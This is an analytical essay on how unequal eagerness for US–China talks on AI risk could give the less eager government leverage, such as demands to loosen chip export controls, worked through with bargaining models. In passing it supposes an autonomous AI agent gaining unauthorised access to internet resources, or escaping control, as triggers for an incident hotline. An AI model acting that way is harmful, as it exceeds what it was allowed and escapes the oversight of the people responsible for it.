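# Unequal demand for US–China talks on AI risk, and the leverage it gives the less eager side

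## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to US export controls, which limit China's access to advanced AI chips.

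The episode fits a more general claim about bargaining. When one government wants talks on AI risk more than the other does, the less eager government can demand concessions for taking part, such as looser chip controls. The eager side is the one that gains more from the talks, or loses more if they fail or come late. Observers disagree about which government that is, and the answer has probably changed more than once since 2023.

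The claim runs together three propositions:

1. The eager side pays more. It gives up something of value that it would have kept had both sides wanted the talks equally.
2. Visible eagerness invites the other side to link issues, that is, to make its cooperation on AI risk depend on some other matter.
3. Agreeing to talk is itself a concession, because it confers standing on the other side or restrains the eager side's other policies.

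Any of these can be true while the others are false. If a government asks for looser chip controls and gets nothing, there is linkage but no concession. An eager government can also make concessions inside the talks, by accepting vaguer language or a broader agenda than it wanted, without anyone mentioning chips. And a meeting can give a government standing it didn't ask for.

Two statements from 2026 give some superficial support to the idea that talking is a concession. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the coming talks that May as a conversation between "the two A.I. superpowers", in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That description gave China some standing, although he also said China was substantially behind. President Donald Trump appeared to show restraint when he told reporters, shortly before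 a November summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, that one does not want to insult China just before arriving there, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But the summit also dealt with tariffs and farm goods, so the remark cannot show that the AI talks restrained him, and his Commerce Department announced tighter chip rules the same day.

### What the talks cover and who runs them

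An AI risk dialogue is a set of official talks between governments on dangers from advanced AI: misuse by people outside any government, accidents, and loss of human control over the systems. Before the Geneva talks, a US official limited the agenda to risk and safety, with an emphasis on advanced systems, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The agenda was more specific by November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that they had agreed to set up a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred word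 for AI, while Beijing calls them an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence.

The incident channel is the clearest example of what taking part would involve. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for an alert would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need domestic rules that require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its companies have built, which is a real disadvantage of taking part. A concession that only compensates for this disadvantage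 is not proof of leverage.

Beijing has wanted a wider agenda. The Chinese account of the Geneva talks, in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), listed global governance alongside technology risks. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates in Geneva also proposed joint research and development projects.

The choice of officials to run the talks also suggests what each government wants from them. In 2024 Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's security staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists delegates from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, supported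 by the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw a specialised channel for managing risk. The choice of officials is limited evidence for this inference, but the Chinese delegates' behaviour was consistent with it.

By 2026 trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks on both sides. In September, China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, the two leads, had held their first dialogue on AI within the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both men also lead the tariff talks.

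### Export controls, linkage and separation

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the White House restricted leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China (South China Morning Post, 2024). One purpose was to obstruct Chinese policies that put commercial advances in chips and AI to military use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The United States has since worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, and in 2026 it also limited foreign access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

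Until November 2026, an exporter needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any of about 40 countries, or to send one anywhere if the buyer had its headquarters in China. A Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned in a third country. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. An exporter now needs a licence whenever it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set volume of computing, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

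Beijing has clear reasons to want looser controls. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top AI laboratories openly complain of too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch their American competitors. It is less clear how much Beijing would concede for a particular relaxation. The best chip China could buy under licence in late 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Bessent said that Chinese orders for it were scarce because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An offer of more H200s might therefore win few concessions. Access to better chips, or to rented ones, could matter more to Beijing, and China's commerce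 ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule on renting.

Issue linkage means making agreement on one matter depend on another. A side payment is what the other party concedes on the second matter in return for agreement on the first. Holding talks hostage is the harshest form of linkage, in which a government withholds or suspends talks from which it would itself benefit, to extract a side payment. Separation is the opposite policy of keeping AI risk talks apart from trade, Taiwan, export controls and other disputes. Washington took this approach before the Geneva talks, when it made clear that its technology protection policies were not open to negotiation.

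Calling a demand about chip controls "linkage" assumes that the controls are separate from the subject of the talks, which is disputed. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, quote the Chinese foreign ministry's objection to American restrictions and pressure "in the field of artificial intelligence". Described that way, chip controls belong on the agenda of any talks about AI, and it is the American side that narrowed the subject. There is no neutral way to settle what counts as the topic, so a better test is whether one government set a condition, such as a Chinese official saying that there would be no second meeting unless the controls changed. The statements that Keaten and Chan quote contain a protest but no condition. Geneva is therefore good evidence that Beijing wanted to talk about chips, but weak evidence that it made further talks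 conditional on concessions.

The American government now separates the AI talks from trade and export controls less clearly than it did. Bessent leads both the AI talks and the trade talks, and his department helped write the November chip rule. The announcement from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent is therefore well placed to trade one of these for another, or to refuse to. But the rule came days before the Shenzhen summit, which does not look like the timing of an official saving it as a bargaining chip.

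### Why the two governments might value talks differently

Trump and Bessent both said in May 2026 that the United States was far ahead of China in AI. They have an interest in saying so, but some Chinese laboratory heads evidently agree, and the financial gap is large. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is nonetheless close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks.

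The American lead in AI does not show whether Washington is the eager or the reluctant side. The country in front meets dangerous capabilities first, on its own networks, which gives it a reason to want an alert system. It also has the most to lose from limits, and Trump gave this reason for caution when he told Fox News that guardrails are hard to agree on between competitors. The country behind could gain from rules that slow the leader and from learning how the leader tests its models, but it might also suspect that any limit would keep it behind. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative to restrict a capability.

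The governments may also differ in how seriously they take loss of control. In Sullivan's account, the Chinese regarded it as abstract because they were using AI in factories and services and were not racing to build a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Remler doubts that they were as uninterested as they claimed. The positions have since moved, and two later remarks, taken alone, would suggest that China is the more worried side. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control. On the same trip, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it needs watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

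A government's demand for AI talks may also depend on the rest of the relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump wanted more Chinese purchases of American farm goods and spoke of Iran and the Strait of Hormuz, while Xi stressed stability and the management of differences, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government that wants calm may value AI talks as one more regular meeting, whatever they achieve on AI, so its demand for talks can be high even if its concern about AI risk is low. Leverage depends on that demand, and Beijing's has not always looked small. Its foreign ministry announced the new dialogue on 19 May 2026, before the White House had formally done so.

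Demand also changes quickly, so a judgement about who is eager should specify the date it applies to. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to keep the dialogue going and found little interest. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, alarmed both governments, and American officials began to explore a channel with Beijing.

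### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on the three propositions, and none is sufficient alone. Theorists can use a formal bargaining model to prove what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a negotiator who loses more from delay gets a smaller share. The proof does not establish whether either government fits the assumptions or how large the effect would be.

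Experiments can isolate the effect of appearing eager. If negotiators randomly assigned to appear eager do worse, the appearance of eagerness explains the difference. But the subjects are mostly ordinary people bargaining for modest sums for about an hour, with no ministries to consult and no further round of tariff talks the next month. The direction of an effect may carry over to governments, but there is less reason to expect its size to.

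Earlier negotiations show how governments act under real pressure, but there are few of them and they differ in many ways at once. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins easier terms. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity negotiations of the Obama years, both of which Washington came to regret. Relying on cases that people remember because they ended badly will make the eager side look like the loser, so a test should also include cases in which the less eager side asked for concessions and did not get them.

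Even with a full record, it would be hard to identify what one side conceded for the sake of talks. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). This is weak evidence of a concession made to bring Beijing to the table, though the timing alone might suggest one, because his administration was then lukewarm about AI talks and the payment was to go to Washington. Nor does the tightening in the November 2026 rule prove that the talks had no effect, since the rule might have been tougher without them. Identifying a concession would require knowing what policy Washington would have adopted had there been no talks to protect, and nobody can observe that.

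Statements by officials and experts are plentiful and are the best guide to each side's arguments, but they may also be bargaining moves. A Chinese official who calls loss of control academic could be giving his honest view or seeking concessions in return for attending talks, and his words would be the same either way. When Bessent says that China is far behind, he is also telling Beijing that Washington can manage without a deal. Omissions can serve a purpose too. The White House statement on Geneva, for example, did not mention export controls, which the Chinese statement explicitly protested. The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, rests on Bessent's account in a television interview. VOA did not find it in any written statement from either government.

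## Bargaining models of unequal eagerness

The idea that whoever cares less has the upper hand originated outside diplomacy. The sociologist Willard Waller studied dating among college students in the 1930s and noticed that partners usually became attached at different paces. In 1938 he argued that if the gap grew large enough, the less attached partner could set the terms of the relationship and exploit the other. This is known as the principle of least interest. *The principle of least interest* surveyed dating couples several times over some years about which partner was more involved. Many couples reported an imbalance, and it tended to last.

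The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. Its dependence is the other party's power over it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with. When a third child moves in and befriends one of them, the befriended child gains power over the old playmate, though neither has become more eager to play.

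A dependent party can respond by wanting less or by finding other partners. Emerson adds that it can join with others so that the stronger party has no alternative partners, or give the stronger party status so that it values the relationship more. Status is easy to offer because recipients often prize it and the giver gives up little. Bessent's remark about "the two A.I. superpowers" would be an easy concession of this kind if Beijing valued it.

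The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to relations between countries in a 1945 book on trade. He later wrote in *Beyond asymmetry* that the book dealt with imbalances in economic relations and how governments might manipulate them. His argument, as Eichengreen summarizes it in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, was that a dominant country could arrange its trade so that a disruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Political scientists now speak of asymmetrical interdependence, a term they associate with Keohane and Nye's *Power and interdependence* (2012). Both countries would lose from a break, but the one that would lose less can use the difference as a source of influence.

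Formal bargaining models address two questions left open so far: how large the advantage is, and why anyone should believe a threat to give up something useful.

### Nash's solution and the size of the payment

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He imposed three conditions on the answer. The two should not settle on one outcome when another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. And if they would pick a certain deal from a list, they should still pick it when some of the other deals are removed. Nash proved that only one outcome meets all three conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. Each party's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what it gets without an agreement.

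Suppose that talks are worth *a* to the eager side and *b* to the less eager side, and that no talks are worth 0 to both. The eager side can also make a side payment *t*, which costs it exactly as much as the other side gains. The eager side then gains *a* − *t* and the other gains *b* + *t*, so Nash's solution is the *t* that maximises

(*a* − *t*)(*b* + *t*).

The two gains always add up to *a* + *b*, so their product is largest when they are equal. This gives

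*t* = (*a* − *b*)/2.

If *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, the eager side pays 4 and each side gains 6. Nash reached the same equal split for bargainers with a common currency, who each get "the same money profit".

The first of the three propositions about eagerness, that the eager side pays more, holds in this model, but that doesn't mean the eager side does badly. If *a* rises to 20 while *b* stays at 2, the payment rises from 4 to 9, and the eager side's net gain also rises, from 6 to 11. A critic who saw only the payment would conclude that the government was wrong to talk, when it had more reason to talk than before. To prove a mistake, the critic would have to show that the payment exceeded what the talks were worth, or that the same talks were available for a smaller payment.

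The model measures net gain from the disagreement point, so the value of talks can double either because the talks have become more useful or because the world without them has become more dangerous. A government that has just learned that its rival's laboratories are careless may gain 11 from talks and still be worse off than it was a month earlier. The calculation does show that it would be even worse off if it refused to make the concession.

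Talks can also leave the less eager side worse off, for example through the disclosures that an incident channel would require. If *b* is −2 and *a* is 10, the formula gives a payment of 6, and each side gains 4. Of that 6, 2 compensates the less eager side for its loss from the talks, and the other 4 is its share of the joint gain.

The case for calling a payment extortion is stronger when *b* is positive, because the less eager side would benefit from the talks without a payment and obtains one by threatening to harm both parties. When *b* is negative, the talks would leave that side worse off without a payment, so its refusal to attend for nothing is no more objectionable than a shopkeeper's refusal to sell below cost. It may still demand a large share of the surplus. The same payment of 6 can look like extortion or a reasonable fee depending on the value of *b*, which outsiders cannot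 see and the recipient has a reason to misstate.

When the side payment consists of relaxing export controls, it is a strong assumption that one side loses exactly what the other gains. If the giver instead loses 2 for each unit the recipient gains, and *a* and *b* are again 10 and 2, Nash's solution gives the recipient a side payment worth only 1.5, and the giver loses 3. If the giver loses 5 for each unit, the solution includes no side payment. By this reasoning, the H200 would make a poor side payment if offering more of them were very damaging politically in Washington.

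### Delay and outside options

Nash's solution leaves out the process of bargaining, so it can't show what happens to a government in a hurry. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process in 1982. In his model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a fixed gain. A side that rejects an offer makes the next proposal one round later. Delay reduces the value of each side's eventual share, at a rate set by that side's discount factor δ. With a factor of 0.9, a share received one round later is worth 90% as much as the same share now.

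The proposer's best offer is the smallest one that the other side would accept, which is just enough to match what the other side could get by waiting and proposing in its turn. Call the first proposer's share *x* and the share that the second side would keep as proposer *y*. Each must leave the other indifferent between accepting and waiting, so 1 − *x* = δ2*y* and 1 − *y* = δ1*x*. Together the two equations give the first proposer

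*x* = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

When both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%, slightly more than half because it moves first. If its own factor is 0.8 and the other side's is 0.95, it gets only about 21%. It would get about 17% if the patient side opened instead, so the order of play matters much less than impatience.

Differences in patience have a large effect in the earlier example, where talks worth 10 to the eager side and 2 to the other create a joint gain of 12. If both sides have a patience factor of 0.9 and the eager side proposes first, it gives up about 3.7, close to Nash's 4. If the factors are 0.8 for the eager side and 0.95 for the other, the eager side gives up 7.5, although the talks are worth the same to each side as before. This can happen without any haggling. In the classic version of the model, as Fearon (1998) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and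 International Cooperation*, the two sides agree at once because both can foresee what waiting would bring.

"Wanting it more" can therefore mean valuing agreement more or losing more from delay. A government that values talks highly but can wait another year concedes more and still keeps half of a larger gain. One that needs a signed text before a summit keeps a smaller share of the gain. The two kinds of eagerness often occur together, since fear of an imminent accident raises both the value of talks and the harm from waiting, but a fixed political deadline raises only the harm from waiting.

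The phrase can also mean having a worse outside option, which is the best a party can do by leaving and acting alone or with others. An outside option has less effect than people tend to suppose, because it changes the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. Suppose the talks are worth 10 to the eager side and 2 to the other, and the two are equally patient, so the eager side pays 4 and each ends up with 6. If the less eager side could get only 3 from some other arrangement, its threat to leave would not be credible. If it could get 8, the eager side would have to match that, and the payment would rise from 4 to 6. The mere existence of other partners, such as a UN forum or a coalition of friendly governments, is therefore little evidence of leverage.

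The result changes if the less eager side gets 3 for as long as there is no agreement, because the stalemate itself suits it. Its disagreement point is then 3 instead of 0. Nash's solution gives it that 3 plus half of the remaining 9, a total of 7.5, and the payment becomes 5.5. A government that is comfortable during a stalemate thus has more leverage than one that could leave for something equally good. It might be comfortable because it is using the time to catch up, or because it believes the other country will encounter the dangerous models first.

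### When a refusal to talk is believable

A government that withholds talks to extract concessions would itself benefit from the talks, so suppose again that *b* is 2. The less eager side announces that it will not talk unless it receives 4, and the eager side replies that it will give nothing. If this is the last chance for an agreement, the less eager side must choose between talks, which are worth 2 to it, and no talks, which are worth 0, so it will talk. If the eager side knows this, it can ignore the announcement.

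Bargainers in Rubinstein's model can make a milder threat: to reject today's offer and propose terms they prefer in the next round. This threat is believable when delay does them little harm and a better deal is likely to follow. A government that threatens to delay talks is therefore more convincing than one that threatens to refuse them forever, and it may do nearly as well. The eager side should ask how much another six months of waiting would hurt the other government, which may be quite different from how much that government would lose if talks never happened.

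The less eager government can make a flat refusal believable by limiting its own ability to back down. Suppose it promises its public that it won't hold AI talks until the other side changes its chip rules, and the embarrassment of breaking that promise would amount to a loss of 3. Talking without a concession is now worth 2 − 3, or −1, so refusing is better. If the eager side can't make a similar commitment, it may have to concede anything up to 10, since even a very small gain is better than none. But the eager side often can. Washington's refusal before Geneva to negotiate over technology protection was an attempt at such a commitment, and a law that took the decision away from the president would be a stronger one. If both governments commit themselves in this way, no talks take place and both are worse off.

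Another model uses repeated play. Suppose the two sides could hold talks every year, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and the terms are fixed for good once either side gives in. If the less eager side talks without payment, it gets 2 a year, which has a present value of 20. If it refuses to talk until it wins a payment of 4 a year, it then gets 6 a year, worth 60 from that point on, so it should be willing to wait up to ten years. If the eager side pays at once, it gets 6 a year, worth 60. If it holds out until the other side talks without payment, it then gets 10 a year, worth 100 from that point on, so it should wait at most four years.

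Waller's intuition holds in these figures, since the side with less at stake can wait longer. But the figures depend on the other side eventually giving in. If the less eager side thinks the other never will, even one year of refusal would lose it 2 for no gain. Both governments therefore have a reason to build a reputation for stubbornness, and the less eager one may refuse talks it wants because it is thinking of the next negotiation, or of a third government watching this one.

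Receiving a payment weakens the less eager side's bargaining position in one respect. The economist Rasmusen builds a model on the observation that whoever has the larger share loses more if the bargaining breaks down, and so has less reason to be tough. In the example, before the payment, the less eager side would lose 2 a year if the talks collapsed and the eager side would lose 10. After it, each would lose 6. The payment removes the imbalance of interest that made it possible, at least as long as the recipient expects it to continue.

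If no side payment is possible and *b* is 2, both governments talk. The eager side gains 10, the other gains 2, and they can bargain only over the content of the talks. This is the strongest theoretical argument for separation, because if the other side believes in the separation, it has no reason to stay away. But the argument depends on *b* being positive. If *b* is −2, separation ends the talks, and each side forgoes the gain of 4 that a linked deal would have given it. A government choosing between the two policies needs some idea of how much its opponent would lose from the talks, and the opponent has every incentive to exaggerate. When these valuations are hidden, eagerness can be a disadvantage even if the underlying interests are equal.

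### Holding out for better terms

Fearon argues that when two governments expect to deal with each other for decades, they can enforce an agreement more easily, since each can punish the other later for cheating, but may find it harder to reach one in the first place. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none but disagree about which is better. Every period without cooperation hurts both states, and each waits for the other to give in. When one gives in, they adopt the deal the other prefers and move on to enforcing it. States that care a great deal about the future have much to gain from years of better terms and lose little by starting a few months later, so both hold out longer on average.

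In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the two states have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. By the same formula, a discount rate of 5% lowers that chance to about 39% and doubles the average wait from one year to two. Tingley also finds that repeated interaction can make outcomes less efficient, and lists several similar earlier works.

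Fearon defines the more powerful state on a given issue as the one that loses less from not cooperating, which is close to the idea of the less eager side used here. In one version of his model, each state knows how much it loses by waiting but is unsure how much the other loses. Under his formula, with a prize worth 1 a year and a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 1.2 a year holds out for about eleven years, while one that loses 1.8 gives in after about fourteen months. The state that loses less gets its way, but it has to hold out to convince the other side.

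In Fearon's model, this result depends on each state being uncertain about how much the other can bear. When each state knows exactly how much the other loses by waiting, the same model can produce the opposite result. A state that loses a lot by waiting will keep waiting only if it expects the other to give in soon, so in an equilibrium with delay the *less* eager state has to concede at the faster rate. Few people would take this as a description of diplomacy, but it does mean that the principle of least interest doesn't hold for bargaining in general.

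The model also restricts the states to two deals. Real negotiators can agree on something in between, and Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer about delay when they can. He cites work by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul suggesting that standoffs persist if each side is unsure how stubborn the other is.

In AI risk talks, the expected length of the relationship probably matters most when the two sides are choosing permanent rules. A government that thinks the first definition of a "serious incident" will bind it for twenty years has a reason to hold out over the wording. It has less reason to hold out over a temporary arrangement for one dangerous model, because the gains may disappear before the two sides agree. An eager government might therefore do better to propose a short, renewable agreement, although the other side could make new demands at each renewal.

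Fearon's explanation for some vague agreements is that neither side expects to be able to enforce a deal, so there is no point in bargaining seriously over its terms. States in that position may instead discuss how to monitor one another, sign something loose for political purposes, or not bargain at all. A side can concede a great deal on paper in such an agreement without giving anything up, so easy agreement on principles is poor evidence that the eager side got what it wanted.

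### Shared safety and who pays for it

An eager government can end up contributing more than its partner even when nobody demands a concession. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) shows how this happens when countries share a common good, such as deterrence of the same enemy. If one ally's forces protect the others, the others have less reason to buy their own. In the simplest version of the model, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally Little Atlantis and buys as much as it would have alone. That is already more than Little Atlantis wants, so Little Atlantis buys nothing.

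The argument also holds when allies are the same size. If two allies have equal incomes but one is more worried about the enemy, the more worried ally will carry a share of the costs even larger than its share of the benefits. It is also in a poor position to threaten its ally, because withholding its own contribution would hurt it more than the ally, and it has less to gain from the small contribution it might extract.

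Olson and Zeckhauser tested the model on NATO's budgets for 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, and across fourteen members the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal, one of the exceptions, had the second-smallest economy and spent 7.7%, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was a national aim rather than an alliance one. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years later, sets out evidence against the model and concludes that the meaning of the free-riding charge is still very much in doubt.

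The nearest parallel in AI is the work that a government can do alone and that makes both countries safer. It might pay for research on controlling advanced systems and publish the results, or force its own companies to guard their models against theft. The more worried government will do more of this work, which lets the other do less. Eagerness is then a disadvantage even without any linkage to chips, and the less eager side can benefit without knowing it.

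The model fits the talks themselves much less well. Big Atlantis can defend Little Atlantis without its help, but an alert line is useless with nobody at the other end. Boyer (1990), in *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing*, points out that the model also assumes allies choose their contributions without consulting each other, and consultation is the purpose of a dialogue. He also lists the assumptions that the alliance produces a single good and that all members are equally efficient at producing it. Neither assumption is reliable here, because the two governments may be worried about different dangers and only one of them may have companies building the systems at issue.

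### Where the assumptions fit badly

Nash assumed that the two bargainers fully know each other's preferences, are equally skilled, and cannot affect each other's welfare without the other's consent. The last condition fails for Washington and Beijing. Either can change its export rules or announce countermeasures while talks are stalled, and an AI agent that escapes control in one country can do damage in the other whether or not their governments are talking. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) added such interactions to Rubinstein's model by letting the parties play a separate game during each period of disagreement. The model can then have several equilibria, so the payments of 4 and 7.5 are illustrations of how the forces work, not forecasts.

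The models also treat each government as a single actor that weighs all its gains and losses together. In practice, the officials who value AI talks may have no authority over chip controls, and those with that authority may value the talks very little. Fearon mentions that the need to assemble a domestic consensus can make new offers very difficult to produce, which would explain some stubbornness unrelated to leverage. Domestic interests also make it harder to say whether a concession is a loss. Looser chip controls may harm American security but bring revenue to American chipmakers, so one part of the country would see the concession as a loss and another would have wanted it anyway.

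The value of talks is harder to fix in advance than the models suppose. The formula treats this value, *b*, as settled once both governments attend, but delegates can attend and say nothing useful, or spend the meeting on another subject. An eager side might concede 4 to get talks it values at 10, then find that they are worth only 3. It would be worse off than if it had not talked, an outcome that Nash's solution excludes by assumption. It could guard against this by making its concessions in stages, for instance holding some back until the two sides have tested the alert line, but then the less eager side has to trust that the later concessions will come.

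Finally, Rubinstein's discount factors stay constant, whereas a government can lose patience as soon as an alarming new AI model appears. A government that expects to be the eager side next year has some reason not to press its advantage now, since the other side may later demand similar concessions from it. That reason is stronger if it expects the other side to remember how it behaved.

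## Issue linkage and the effect of showing eagerness

Bargaining models assume that the eager side can compensate the other, but governments seldom give each other cash for attending a meeting. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes two neighbours who would each give eight hours a week to have a scout troop, but one of them must be scoutmaster, which takes ten. Both would gain if the other did a few hours of the scoutmaster's gardening in return, but they may never arrange this. Adding a second issue to a negotiation gives the eager side something to offer. In talks on AI risk, Washington could offer looser chip controls if it is the eager side, and Beijing could offer to buy more American farm goods if it is.

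### Exchange, threat or a single subject

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals to link issues seemed to come from countries trying to extend their power in one field to others. They added that countries may also link issues for a more benign reason, to make an ordinary exchange. Suppose that Washington would gain 10 units of benefit from talks, while Beijing would lose 2 because of what it would have to disclose. Suppose also that a modest loosening of chip controls would leave Washington 3 units worse off and Beijing 5 better off. Neither government would make its concession without the other's, but together the two steps leave Washington 7 units better off and Beijing 3, without any threats. In this form "chips for safety" is a trade, and a critic has to dispute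 the estimated gains and losses.

Adding an issue to a negotiation can also do harm. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that it can create room for agreement, give one side a gain through the use of power, or destroy room for agreement that already existed. For example, if Beijing insists on looser chip export controls, and Washington would lose more from loosening them than it would gain from the talks, Beijing gets neither the chips nor the talks.

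The same demand is a threat if Beijing would gain from the talks anyway but says it will stay away unless the chip rules change. This is close to what Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, calls threat-induced linkage, and he notes that Daniel Ellsberg called such situations "blackmail" in 1959. Stein also points out that killing a hostage is irreversible, while some other threatened acts can be undone, and that this difference affects credibility. The phrase "holding talks hostage" is therefore slightly misleading, because a government that walks out can return later.

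A government may also link two issues because it sees them as parts of the same problem. *Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980) attributes this kind of linkage to changes in what governments know and want, which lead them to redefine the issues. Chips and safety are easy to link in this way because computing power helps determine who can build dangerous systems. This supports Beijing's view that chip controls belong on the agenda, but an American official can answer that the controls are a safety measure and that loosening them would increase the danger the talks are meant to reduce.

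Haas looks for evidence that negotiators are regrouping items under a larger heading and that all of them are coming to accept the idea that joins the items. By that standard the link at Geneva was one-sided at most, because Washington did not accept it. It is still unclear whether Beijing believed in it. One way to find out would be to offer Beijing tariff relief worth as much to it as the chips, which should satisfy it if the link was tactical but not if it thinks the subjects are inseparable.

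Linkage can help the eager side too. In another of Schelling's examples, two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 4 to one party and 2 to the other. If these are safety projects, the more worried government would be the one that values them at 4. When the governments consider the projects separately, the worried one pays for both, because the other would never do either alone. The worried government then gains 2 and the other gains 4. But if the worried government can make its work on one project depend on the other government's doing the second, the other government would pay 3 for benefits worth 4, and should agree. The worried government then gains 5 and the other gains 1. For this to work, the other government has to believe that the worried one would otherwise abandon both projects, even though that would forfeit the gain of 2 it could get by paying for both. If the threat is believable,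 linkage reverses the free riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described among allies.

### What visible alarm does to the price

In these examples each side knows what the talks are worth to the other. Suppose instead that the eager side values them at either 8 or 3, and only it knows which. The less eager side values them at 0 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it request for a concession in return for talks. The eager side would accept a request for 3 in either case, so asking for 3 brings in 3 for certain. It would accept a request for 8 only if its value is high, so asking for 8 brings in 8*q* on average, where *q* is the probability of the high value. The less eager side therefore asks for 8 once it thinks *q* is above 3/8, or 37.5%.

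Suppose the less eager side first estimates a 30% chance that the eager side would accept a demand for concessions worth 8. Demanding 8 would yield only 2.4 on average, so it asks for 3. Then an alarming new model appears, officials in the eager country make worried speeches, and the estimate rises to 50%. Demanding 8 would now yield 4 on average, so the less eager side raises its demand to 8. If the new estimate is accurate, there is a 50% chance that no talks occur.

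The speeches can do this without changing what the talks are worth. A government that always valued them at 8 would have gained 5 before the speeches and gains nothing after them. When the chance of a high value is 50%, demanding more raises the less eager side's average gain from 3 to 4 and cuts the eager side's from 2.5 to zero. Their combined gain falls by 1.5, which is the average value of the talks that no longer happen.

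The size of the jump depends on the less eager side losing nothing if the talks don't happen. If the talks are worth 2 to that side, it loses that value when the other side refuses, so it should ask for 8 only when *q* is above 1/2. If the talks are worth −2 to it, it should ask for 8 whenever *q* is above 1/6.

The example also assumes that the less eager side cannot lower its demand after a refusal. If it could, it would take a refusal of 8 as a sign that the eager side's value was 3, and ask for 3 next. A government whose value was 8 could foresee this and refuse 8 too. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would concede at most 3.5 at once, which leaves it 4.5, the same as the discounted gain from conceding 3 a round later. With a factor of 0.5, it would concede up to 5.5. Showing alarm therefore does the most harm to a government that is in a hurry, or that is negotiating just before a fixed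 date such as a summit, when the first demand may also be the last.

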